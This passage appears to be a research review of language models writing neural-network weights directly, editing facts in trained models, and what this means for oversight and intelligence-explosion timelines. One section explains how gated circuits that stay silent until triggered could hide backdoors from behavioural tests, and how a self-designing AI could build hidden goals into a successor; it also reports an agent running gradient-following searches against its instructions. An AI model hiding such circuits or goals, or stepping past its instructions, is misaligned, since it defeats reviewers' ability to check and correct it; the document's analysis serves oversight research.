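| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | All 10^16 sixteen-digit numbers | Follow the internal sums digit by digit | 0.1 seconds |
| King under attack in chess | 194,618 | All boards with sensibly placed kings | Automated logical proof | 63 seconds |
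| Shortest path between two points | 177 | Maps of any size, for distances up to 4,096 | Prove one step, then extend the proof to any number of steps | 2 seconds |

Testing every card number at a million a second would take more than 300 years. The proof is fast because the network's internal sums can reach only 145 different states across all those numbers.

Twelve of the 15 networks are exact, including the calendar network, which needed one correction. The Claude model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date off by one day, and changing that number fixed it. The proofs also show where a network stops working. The team correctly predicted that the shortest-path network would first fail after 820 steps of length 5, a distance of 4,100.

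The team then generated 30 new specifications with random details, so no model could have seen them before. Opus 5.5 got one attempt at each. Its ten networks for checksums, ten for routing network traffic and five for calendars were all provably exact. Its five networks for calculating an imaginary income tax were within 11 cents of the right answer for every whole-dollar income. An open model with 27 billion weights passed 23 of the 30 tests. However, the instructions contained a small hint about how to build such networks, and the specifications were new examples of familiar kinds of problem.

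### Why training fails on some of these tasks

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architectures by gradient descent, and the training failed in five ways. They proved why two of those failures happen.

Gradient descent cannot learn the weight of an input that is always zero in the training data. In the tripling network, the slope was 2 × input × error, so an input of 0 makes the slope 0 whatever the error is. If a calendar network has a separate input for each century and its training dates all come from the 1900s and 2000s, gradient descent never makes a useful update to the weights for the 1700s, and more dates from the same two centuries will not help.

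Checksums cause a different problem. The standard check on a card number doubles every second digit, adds everything up (counting a doubled 7, or 14, as 1 + 4) and accepts the number if the total ends in 0. Changing any one digit makes a valid number invalid, so a network that has learned to use 15 of the 16 digits still does little better than guessing, and the loss doesn't reflect its progress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for this family of checksums, the slopes are almost the same whichever checksum produced the examples. The differences shrink exponentially as the numbers get longer, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which checksum to learn.

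These proofs identify real weaknesses of gradient descent. But the language model succeeded where training failed because it had read the rule. If it had seen only dates from two centuries, it too would have needed another source for the calendar of other centuries. When someone can state the rule exactly, a conventional program is usually the better tool, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. They expect written networks to be useful on chips that can run only networks, or as exact parts within a larger trained model. Control systems are another possible use. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a written network that steers a real tractor.

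### Tasks that need more than a rule

Addition, Breakout and checksums have rules that are known or easy to discover, need only small networks and require almost no knowledge of the world. A general AI model would have to do many tasks that lack these advantages. Two of the November experiments tested written networks on tasks that lack some of them, and the results were much weaker.

Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Nobody can state an exact rule for this task. The model designed networks that detect strokes, loops and bars, then compare the results with several imagined versions of each digit. These networks were right 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 percent right, and training the same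 network on 60,000 images gets 97 percent.

Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would have to do much better at this, because writing its own image recognisers is one of its early steps. Three attempts by one language model, GPT-6 Astra, are too few to show how far off that is, especially since GPT-6 Astra had no images to study and Agent-4 would have as many as it needed. The attempts do show that skill at translating a plan into weights doesn't help much when the plan is poor.

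*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, by Ok and Lee, tests knowledge of the world. Three language models built networks to answer four-option school science questions after seeing only ten examples. When they could choose the design, all three abandoned the transformer for a large table of facts. Each row holds one sentence, such as "hollow bones make birds light enough to fly", with a weight for each important concept in it. To answer a question, the network searches for a row that matches both the question and one of the options. For a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the best row for "hollow bones" scored 70 in Opus 5.5's network, and no wrong option scored more than 22.

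| Network | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 questions | 33% |
| Two-layer transformer, weights written by Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Larger standard networks, weights written by Opus 5.5 | 43% |
| Table of facts, first version by Opus 5.5 | 51% |
| Table of facts, fifth version by Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on the same 3,358 questions | 82% |

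The larger standard networks had up to 2.6 billion weights and the first table had fewer than a million, so extra size did not help a writer that had nothing more to put in the network. The table is also easy to correct, because a mistake can be traced to a sentence and fixed with little effect on other answers. Deleting one fact changed about one answer in the test of 3,530 questions. In a transformer, by contrast, many facts share the same weights. Opus 5.5's written transformer did worse than an ordinary keyword search through the sentences it contained.

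The first version of the table held 4,288 facts and cost $29, or less than a cent per fact. Four rounds of improvement brought the total cost to $144 but raised the score by less than four points. Returns were already falling quickly, although this was repeated editing and not recursive self-improvement, since Opus 5.5 did not change between rounds.

The written table beat every network trained from scratch because 3,358 questions are too few to learn science from. Opus 5.5 had already learned the science in its own training and only had to write some of it down. Qwen3.5-0.8B had also learned from a large amount of text before it was given any of the questions, and it answered far more of them correctly than any written network did.

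## Whether abilities can be written into a large trained model, and checked

A language model that writes a network from scratch has to supply everything in it. If it adds to an already trained model instead, that model can supply the language and general knowledge. In November 2026, several researchers used this approach to put exact procedures into language models with about 1 to 4 billion weights. These models are far larger than any network a language model has written from scratch with good results, though the largest K2-Horizon model is about 90 times bigger than these.

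### An AI agent adds to small language models

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working through the coding tool Claude Code, access to the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent had to add abilities without using backpropagation or fitting any weight to correct answers. It could study the weights freely but could run the model only 50 times per session, on up to 512 prompts each time. For multiplication, it could practise on numbers of up to 6 digits, and the final test used numbers of up to 20 digits.

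In 54 of 55 sessions, the agent left the original weights unchanged and added neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens) to the existing layers. Nearly every group of additions has a gate, a number that multiplies the group's output and is exactly 0 unless the prompt has the expected form. One multiplication module added 6,252 neurons and 100 heads to 12 of the Qwen model's 28 layers.

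Rivadeneira Quintero compared the modules with ordinary adapters, trained by gradient descent on as many practice examples as the agent could have run. For the Qwen model, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Original model, reasoning step by step | Written module | Module, new wording | Trained adapter | Adapter, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow seven objects through a series of swaps | 18 | 99 | 93 | 81 | 29 |
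| Work out who is lying | 84 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 56 |
| Decide whether a walk ends where it began | 81 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 76 |
| Evaluate a true-or-false expression | 87 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Multiply numbers too long for the original | 0.3 | 100 | – | 1 | – |

The adapters did well on most tasks when the wording stayed the same, so the modules' advantage is on longer numbers and new phrasing. Part of the advantage on new phrasing may come from the instructions, because the agent's manual for later sessions included a warning that the sentences would vary. The modules still need a prompt close to the expected form. On the walking task, the combined Gemma model answered every question correctly when the walker always faced forward, but only 58 percent when the walker turned, where guessing would get half right.

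Five modules together raised the Qwen model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 20 to 41. A model with 7 billion weights from the same family scores 35. The whole gain came from 6 of the benchmark's 24 parts, and scores on the other 18 did not change. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the modified model's predictions were identical to the original's when both ran at the same numerical precision. The method therefore added specific skills without improving or harming the model's general ability.

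Successful sessions on these tasks took a median of 4.5 hours, and 5 of the 50 sessions reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module. Four of the 45 finished modules had small side effects. In Gemma, no multiplication module worked alongside the object-tracking modules. The agent also had a manual, which included designs that had worked in earlier sessions for three of the five kinds of task. For the other two, the walking and true-or-false tasks, the manual specified only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuits itself.

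### Giving a circuit its own dimensions

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) puts circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers of up to six digits into two larger models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits' weights are compiled, so no language model had to design them. The method shows how a circuit can sit inside a trained model without disturbing it.

For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. In both of Sah's models, the list has 2,560 entries. The trained model uses all of them, so a circuit cannot simply take some over. When Sah cleared space for one among the least-used directions in Granite, the model's perplexity rose from 14 to 1,743, which means it could barely predict text. His solution has four steps:

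1. **Lengthen the list.** Granite gets 1,140 new entries and Qwen gets 2,555. The digits in the prompt put their values into the new entries.
2. **Keep the two parts separate.** Every weight that would connect an old entry to a new one is 0. The original layers go on using the old entries, and the circuit works in the new ones. They meet at the end, where the circuit raises the score of the correct next digit.
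3. **Correct the normalisation.** Before each calculation, the model divides the list by its typical size, the square root of the average squared entry. For the list (3, 4), that is √(25/2), or 3.54, so the 3 becomes 0.85. Adding two zeros lowers the typical size to √(25/4), or 2.5, and the 3 becomes 1.2. Multiplying by √(2/4), the square root of the old length over the new, brings it back to 0.85. In Granite, the correction is √(2,560/3,700), or 0.83.
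4. **Protect the circuit's own numbers.** Normalisation also rescales the new entries, by a factor that changes from token to token. The circuit therefore stores a 1 beside each value. If a 7 and its 1 shrink to 1.4 and 0.2, dividing one by the other still gives 7.

A gate keeps the circuit silent on other text, and it never switched on in 11,134 passages that should not have triggered it. Sah also removed the parts of the method one at a time. Leaving out the normalisation correction had these effects on the percentage of correct answers:

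| Version | Granite, arithmetic | Granite, science questions | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 77 | 74 | 93 |
| With the circuit | 97 | 77 | 99.7 | 93 |
| With the circuit, normalisation uncorrected | 92 | 58 | 50 | 39 |
| With an adapter trained on 12,800 examples | 42 | – | 62 | – |

The damage is worse in Qwen because its list doubles in length, which makes every old entry about 41 percent too large, compared with 20 percent in Granite.

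The Granite circuit has only 1.33 million nonzero weights, but filling the rest of the longer tables with zeros nearly doubles the model, from 3.7 to 7.2 billion weights. Storing the circuit separately avoids most of this increase. The model then needs 7.9 gibibytes of memory, compared with 6.8 for the original.

### Programs and models inside other models

Compiled weights can also implement a program that runs other programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, March 2026) describes work at the company Percepta that put an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple low-level programming language, into a seven-layer transformer. The transformer receives a program as tokens and runs it by writing out every step. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

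To run a program, the transformer has to find the value it last stored in a given memory slot. Each stored value has a label made from its slot number *j*, and a search for slot *i* gives it the score 2*ij* − *j*², which is highest when *j* equals *i*. When *i* is 5, for example, slot 5 scores 25 and slots 4 and 6 score 24. The labels have only two dimensions, which lets the software find the highest score without checking every earlier step. After a million steps, a search takes a few dozen comparisons at most, and the program can keep running at more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

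Percepta published its article without code or weights. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com describes how an AI system, directed by a software architect with no background in machine learning, rebuilt a smaller version in a day and a half. This version has 12 operations and 964 compiled weights, and it matched an ordinary interpreter step for step on every test program. A network trained by gradient descent for the same abilities learned to fetch two numbers but could not reliably add them.

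In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small network that had learned to tell children's stories, which is harder than compiling a program because nobody had written down the network's rules. They trained the network by gradient descent, restricting its calculations to small whole numbers so that the larger model's rounding could not change them. They placed a copy in 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The copy produced exactly the same characters as the original network in every run they checked, and the larger model's own continuations stayed the same in 15 of 16 tests.

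This matters for AI-designed successors because it moves learned content, not just a known algorithm, from one model to another. But the transfer wasted a lot of storage. The story network's 5.7 million nonzero weights would fit in about 6 megabytes at one byte each, yet the combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, about eleven times the size of the host alone. The restrictions also seem to have weakened the story network, since it predicted text less well than a published network with only 260,000 weights. And nobody had to understand what the network had learned in order to copy it.

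### Why not call a tool?

Language models can already write a line of code, send it to an ordinary computer and read the answer. In Sah's tests, this approach got 100 percent of the arithmetic right without changing any weights. Chawla and Dhiman likewise accept that a separate small model could run on the same machine as the host and might need fewer resources.

Arithmetic is also rarely a model's main limitation. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect external calculator for word problems with large numbers, and its score rose only from 23.5 to 32 percent. On the problems it still got wrong, the model had usually set up the wrong calculation or made some other mistake that a calculator cannot fix. A perfect arithmetic circuit inside the model would not fix those mistakes either.

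Tzamos replies that a program running inside the model leaves every step in view, while a tool returns only an answer. This advantage is weak, because ordinary software can also keep a log. @austegard.com suggests a better one, which is that gradients can pass through a calculation inside the network, so the rest of the model could learn to use it. But that requires continuing to train by gradient descent. Sah points to settings where security rules forbid a model from running outside code.

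The best reason to write an ability into the weights may be that the model can then use it quickly, within a single step of thought. The Qwen model worked out who was lying 52 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 84 percent when it reasoned at length. With the written module, it was right every time without any visible reasoning. A model that needed such an operation thousands of times while solving a problem could not stop to call a tool each time. None of these experiments tested whether a written circuit helps with that kind of reasoning.

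### Changing a stored fact

Researchers have been rewriting small parts of trained models since before the term "weight-space programming" existed. ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one fact at a time, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

To locate the fact, ROME runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records its internal signals. It then scrambles the name, so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and restores the recorded signals one by one. The answer tends to come back when ROME restores the signals in certain middle layers at the last token of the name. ROME treats a table of weights there as a store, in which the signal for the Eiffel Tower is a key, *k*, and the table's output is the value, which carries the fact. Gradient descent finds a new value that makes the model answer "Rome", and a formula changes the table,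 *W*, to produce it:

new *W* = *W* + (new value − old value) × *u*

Here *u* is a list of numbers that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* and as little as possible when multiplied by other keys.

An edit that changes other facts as little as possible can still change some of them. Consider a store with two weights, 2 and 5, which multiplies them by the two numbers in a key and adds the results. If the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the output is 2, which might stand for Paris. To get 7, for Rome, an editor can raise the first weight to 7. A fact with the key (0, 1) still gives 5, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) moves from 5.2 to 8.2. Lowering the second weight to 1.25 would restore the 5.2 but change the output for (0, 1) from 5 to 1.25. A real store has thousands of dimensions, but it also holds far more facts than dimensions, so the same problem can arise.

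MEMIT, which followed in the same year, changes thousands of facts at once by spreading the edits over several layers. In practice, though, corrections arrive over time, and the damage accumulates as they are made one by one. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples in which Llama-3-8B, after 2,000 to 20,000 successive edits by earlier methods, often produced garbled text or lost the edited facts, especially the oldest. Edits about the same subject can interfere much sooner. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method built for such edits scored 67 percent on a similar model after 20 edits and 59 percent after 40.

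Recent editors last much longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two from 2025 that still worked after 20,000 edits and traced their stability to a shared step. Both editors track the average and variation of the signals behind earlier edits, and use these to rescale each new edit. This keeps the changes small and makes them point in nearly unrelated directions, so they interfere less. Removing the step made performance collapse. When the step was in place, early edits helped later ones by making the averages more accurate. *HiEdit* presents an editor that instead learns which layers to change for each fact. The paper groups one of the two 2025 editors with the methods that often failed, so the results still depend on how researchers test the editors.

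Even 20,000 facts take up a tiny part of a large model's capacity. At 14 bits each, as in Basareh and colleagues' experiments, they come to 35 kilobytes, while the largest K2-Horizon model could hold about 95 gigabytes. The usual tests check whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. They do not check whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changes its advice on which airport to use. These editors also calculate gradients for every fact, so they use gradients in a more targeted way but do not replace them.

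### What rewriting a large model would require

Adding a module to a model requires much less understanding than rewriting the model's existing parts. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent had to find out how the model represents digits and names, but not how it writes an essay. To redesign the model, an AI would have to know what each important part does, what else depends on it, and what a better version would be.

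In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) show that leading models can already make useful changes to weaker ones. On six tasks, the edited models did as well as models fine-tuned on the same examples. In most runs, the editor measured how a few examples in the prompt shifted the model's internal signals, then wrote that shift into the weights. The edited model no longer needs the examples, but the edit saves an ability the model already had when prompted. The edited models also did worse when the wording changed.

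A designer would also want to reuse improvements from one generation to the next. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs that examine a network and calculate an edit for it. The same program worked when run on a separately trained network, but copying the finished edit to that network did not. An AI could therefore build a library of improvements if it stored the programs rather than the edits they calculate.

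WeightBench gives the clearest measure of the remaining gap. Marasini and colleagues asked models to repair faults such as endless repetition and flattery in networks ranging from tiny controllers to a 7-billion-weight language model. A repair that lowers the network's other abilities by 10 percent loses a fifth of its score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57 but did not attempt four of the tasks, and two of the other four models scored zero on those tasks.

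Another group of tasks mixed possible repairs with impossible ones. A model that gets stuck in loops may still have mathematical skills that a small edit can restore, but no small edit can add skills it never learned. The three Claude models scored about 0.5 at telling these cases apart, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. An AI that cannot tell whether a skill is missing or blocked is a long way from redesigning itself as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

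These scores may understate what the models can do. Marasini and colleagues had not yet reviewed any of the attempts whose scores their audit had set to zero. Their own solutions to half of the tasks used help that the models did not get, such as fitting by gradient descent, so some tasks may be impossible to solve by reading weights alone. But the largest network was only about a 54th the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, and no comparable test exists for leading models.

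### Easier to check, or harder?

Some people expect written weights to make AI easier to oversee, because each part comes with a plan and the program that built it. Written weights also leave less to read. Lehmann found that 99 percent of the weights were exactly zero in 21 transformers that another team had written for language tasks.

The record of how an AI wrote the weights can also reveal broken rules. An independent audit of Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment traced the weights in all 55 sessions back to the code that had calculated them. Nobody could trace a trained weight back to a reason in this way. In 21 sessions, the agent had set some of the constants with a small numerical search, and in 13 of these the search followed slopes, against the letter of the agent's instructions. None of the searches used the correct answers.

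Unlike some of the small networks that language models wrote, these additions to trained models are not provably correct on every input, however well they did in tests. The addition modules can fail when 5 to 8 neighbouring columns each add up to 9, because a carry then has to pass through more columns than the circuit can handle. One column in ten adds up to 9 by chance, so a given set of eight columns will all do so once in 100 million random problems, and a random test will almost never include such a case. The five multiplication modules passed their test on one type of chip, but on a laptop, three of them failed on a problem that all five had solved on the chip.

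Even a circuit that computes correctly can make the model containing it perform worse. An early version of Sah's circuit for Granite wrote each digit of its answer as a separate token, while Granite normally puts up to three digits in one token. The model misread the results, and its score on mathematical word problems fell from 68 to 37 percent. The circuit had done the arithmetic correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong.

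Others expect oversight to become harder as AI authors improve. One reason is that even readable code, like Agent-5's in *AI 2027*, could be too long for people to check. If an AI rewrote the largest K2-Horizon model and each line of code replaced 1,000 weights, the code would have 379 million lines. A thousand people who each checked 1,000 lines a day would need more than a year, by which time the design might be several generations out of date. Other AI systems could do the checking, but people would have to trust those systems. Proofs could replace some of the reading, but only where someone can state exactly what the network should do, such as compute a checksum. Nobody has an exact definition of honest advice.

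The other reason is that an AI that designs its successor also has to decide what the successor will aim for. If its own goals differ from its developers', it could build them in. This has been argued but not yet shown experimentally. Training can also produce unwanted goals, but an AI that writes the weights could deliberately hide them where reviewers are least likely to look.

Sah's circuits show that hiding something in a model would be technically easy. They add exactly nothing to the model's output until the right text appears, which is why they do so little damage. A harmful circuit built the same way would also have no effect until triggered, so ordinary tests of behaviour might not find it. Sah recommends inspecting the weights as well, by comparing the model's dimensions with the official ones and looking for isolated blocks, unusual numbers of zeros and extreme values. These checks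 work because trained weights look different from written ones. If an AI wrote an entire successor, there would be no official version to compare it with, and every part would look written.

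## How much progress would speed up if training runs shrank or disappeared

If an AI could write a complete and reliable successor without training it, the time saved would depend on what else developers had to do between one model and the next.

Suppose a company needs 270 days to design a model and 90 days to train it, for a full cycle of 360 days. Removing the training run cuts the cycle to 270 days, so new models arrive 1.33 times as often. If AI makes design ten times faster, the cycle lasts 27 + 90 = 117 days. Removing training then cuts it to 27 days, so new models arrive 4.33 times as often. Eliminating training runs therefore speeds up progress most after AI has taken over the research.

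| Training time | Cycle with 270 days of design | Cycle with 27 days of design | Cycle with 2.7 days of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 360 days | 117 days | 92.7 days |
| 45 days | 315 days | 72 days | 47.7 days |
| 9 days | 279 days | 36 days | 11.7 days |
| None | 270 days | 27 days | 2.7 days |

Until design becomes extremely fast, cutting a training run to nine days gives most of the benefit of eliminating it. Written weights should therefore be compared with shorter training as well as with today's training. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reported matching the base version of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation. A company that achieved the same reduction and used all of it to shorten training could finish a 90-day run in under two days. Leading developers probably already have better training recipes than DeepSeek's,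 so they would gain less. Developers also usually use such savings to train better models, as Magic did when it went on to train one with ten times as much computation.

In practice, design and training overlap, because researchers keep working while a model trains. If the overlap were perfect, new models would arrive every 270 days in the original example and every 90 days with faster design. Removing training would then make no difference to the original schedule, and would make the faster one 3.33 times as fast, compared with 4.33 times without overlap. But a model can't help design its successor until its own training has finished, so overlap doesn't remove the training delay from the feedback loop.

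### Why five doublings become six

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether retraining would stop a software intelligence explosion. He starts from the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His best guess is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the growth model, this number is 1 ÷ (λ − β).

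That figure ignores retraining. With retraining, each cycle has a research step and a training step, and the whole cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research step. The company can use a doubling in training efficiency to train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable model in half the time, but not both. It therefore needs a sixth doubling, used only to halve the training step.

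Retraining causes a small delay. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings. All the doublings then take 7.7 months in total. If retraining raises the number from five to six, they take 9.2 months, about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number from one to two, and the total rises from 2 months to 3.4. With the central values that Davidson and Houlden later used (a λ of 0.3 and an *r* of 1.2), the number rises from 20 to 21, and the total rises by 5 percent.

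This analysis assumes that a run with half as much computation takes half as long. That may not hold for very short runs, because gradient steps have to happen one after another. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 pre-training steps. If each step took at least a second, the run would last at least five days, however many chips the company had. Developers can take fewer steps by using more data in each one, but only up to a point.

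### A sudden start with long training runs

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model, which gave a much longer delay. It begins just after a company has trained the first AI able to do all AI research. That training run took 100 days and used 10^29 operations. Software then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The company uses half its computing power to find better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. In a second version of the spreadsheet, better algorithms improve the AI immediately, as a better prompt would.

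The model's productivity depends on all the training it has had, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms at the time. Progress is slow at first because the new training takes months to outweigh the 100 days the company did with old algorithms. In the first 60 days, half the chips do as much work as all of them did in 30 days of the original run. Better algorithms make that work count for about twice as much, so total training rises by 60 percent.

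The results depend on how many software doublings it takes to double the pace of progress when the company doesn't need to retrain. The last three columns give the months until the model's equations reach infinity, though a real explosion would hit some limit first.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | First doubling of software, with research labour held fixed | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
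|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long if it follows a 100-day training run, and about twice as long if it follows a 30-day run. Forethought concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already become shorter, or cheaper ways of running and adjusting finished models brought large gains. It called the work a rough research note, and some of the note's figures conflict. After 200 days, the efficiency-adjusted training total is 13 times its starting value in a table but 100 times in the text.

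The two analyses differ because they assume different lengths for training runs once progress has sped up. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over research so suddenly that runs still last 100 days when software is already improving ten times as fast. In the simpler analysis, the company shortens its runs as progress speeds up, so they are already brief by then. AI-written weights could therefore save more time if AI takes over research more abruptly.

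### How long a run is worth doing

Companies would have a strong reason to shorten their training runs. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one started months later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2 months) are not worth doing.

The calculation is short. Suppose a company must finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Each day of waiting costs a day of training but raises the efficiency of all the remaining days. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI's central figures are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, so

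*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year

and 1 ÷ 1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If software doubled every month on a fixed stock of chips during an intelligence explosion, *g* would be 8.3 per year and the same formula would give a best run length of 44 days. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, the best length halves, as Forethought's simpler analysis assumes. A 100-day run at the start of an explosion would make sense only if the company had not expected the acceleration.

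Recent evidence suggests that progress has already begun to speed up, even though AI doesn't yet do all the research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Both larger training runs and better software can lower the loss, so this doesn't mean that software is improving seven times as fast.

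Leading runs may also need less computation than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each. That is less than a thousandth of the figure in Forethought's spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could do 10^26 operations in about 35 hours, ignoring the limit on how quickly steps can follow one another. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't keep such a run at three months. McCandlish did not say how long the runs took, so it is unclear whether they have become shorter.

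### Ord's theorem

Forethought's models reach infinity because they let the cycle become arbitrarily short. Ord studied what happens if it can't, focusing on the generation time, which is the length of one cycle. He compares the loop in which AI improves AI to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to hear, but a step in AI development can last months.

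Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ the ability gained in it. Ord proves that ability goes to infinity by a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- **The cycle lengths have a finite sum:** *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … < ∞
- **The gains have an infinite sum:** Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … = ∞

Infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that ability levels off. Huge gains can't compensate for cycles that don't shorten enough.

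An example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In 1985, he imagined AI systems taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. A minimum cycle length changes the result completely:

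| Shortest possible cycle | Computer speed after 4 years | Computer speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 times the original | About 260,000 times the original |
| 3 months | 32 times the original | 512 times the original |

If each cycle takes some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability stays finite at every date, even if the gains per cycle keep growing. In the equation behind Yudkowsky's "stall or explode" argument, an exponent of 2 takes ability from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If the AI instead has to wait a full unit before it can use each gain, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which is still much faster than exponential growth.

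The theorem is less helpful when cycle length has no clear minimum. Suppose the first cycle takes a day. If the *n*th takes 1/*n* days, the total time grows without limit and ability can't become infinite by any date. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 days, infinitely many cycles fit into 101 days. Yet the first million cycles take 14.4 days on the first schedule and 13.5 on the second, so nobody could tell from measurements which kind of explosion was under way. Ord accepts that measurements can't distinguish cases this close to the boundary, but he thinks a minimum generation time is likely anyway.

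A minimum training time wouldn't make an intelligence explosion slow or safe. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

### What written weights would and would not shorten

Written weights would lower the minimum generation time by removing the training run. The remaining steps in each cycle would then set the new minimum. Suppose each model takes 27 days to design, 90 to train and 30 to test. Removing training cuts the cycle from 147 days to 57, making it 2.6 times as fast, compared with 4.33 times without testing. If design took only 2.7 days, removing training would make the cycle 34 times as fast without testing but only 3.8 times as fast with it.

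Testing could also take longer as models improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on recursive self-improvement, warns that the increasing resources needed for validation may limit growth, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the validation work before a large training run now takes as much computation as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. Some of that work presumably tests the training recipe. A company that didn't train its models could skip that part, but would still need experiments to find out which designs work.

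Shorter training runs would not speed up chip-making. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it grows nearly 2.5-fold during a 360-day cycle but only 7 percent during a 27-day one. A company with very short cycles would have to get almost all of each generation's improvement from software, so each generation might improve by less.

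Writing weights directly would save time only if an AI could work out what to write faster than gradient descent could find it. In Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment, adding an ability took a median of 4.5 hours. At that rate, adding 500 abilities one after another would take 94 days, longer than the training run in the example. Copies of the AI could work in parallel, but some of their additions might interfere with one another, as a few of the modules in that experiment did.

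Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of an explosion from whether one happens at all. He uses a reproduction number, *R*, like the one for an infectious disease. An improvement in AI leads to further improvements in later models, and if *R* is above 1, its effect grows from cycle to cycle. However fast the research becomes, that effect can't grow faster than

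ln *R* ÷ τ

where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement starts to help with further research. Burtsev uses a delay of half a year as an illustration. If *R* is 2, the effect of an improvement then doubles every six months at most. If training accounts for three of those months, removing it would allow a doubling every three months.

In Burtsev's model, shortening the delay doesn't change *R*, so it can speed up an explosion but not start one. *R* does depend on the share of each improvement that survives testing and reaches the next model. Suppose *R* would be 2 if everything survived. If three-quarters survives with ordinary training, *R* is 1.5. If an AI could write new models instantly but only 45 percent of the improvement survived, because many of the models failed their tests, *R* would be 0.9, and the effect of each improvement would fade away even though cycles were much shorter.

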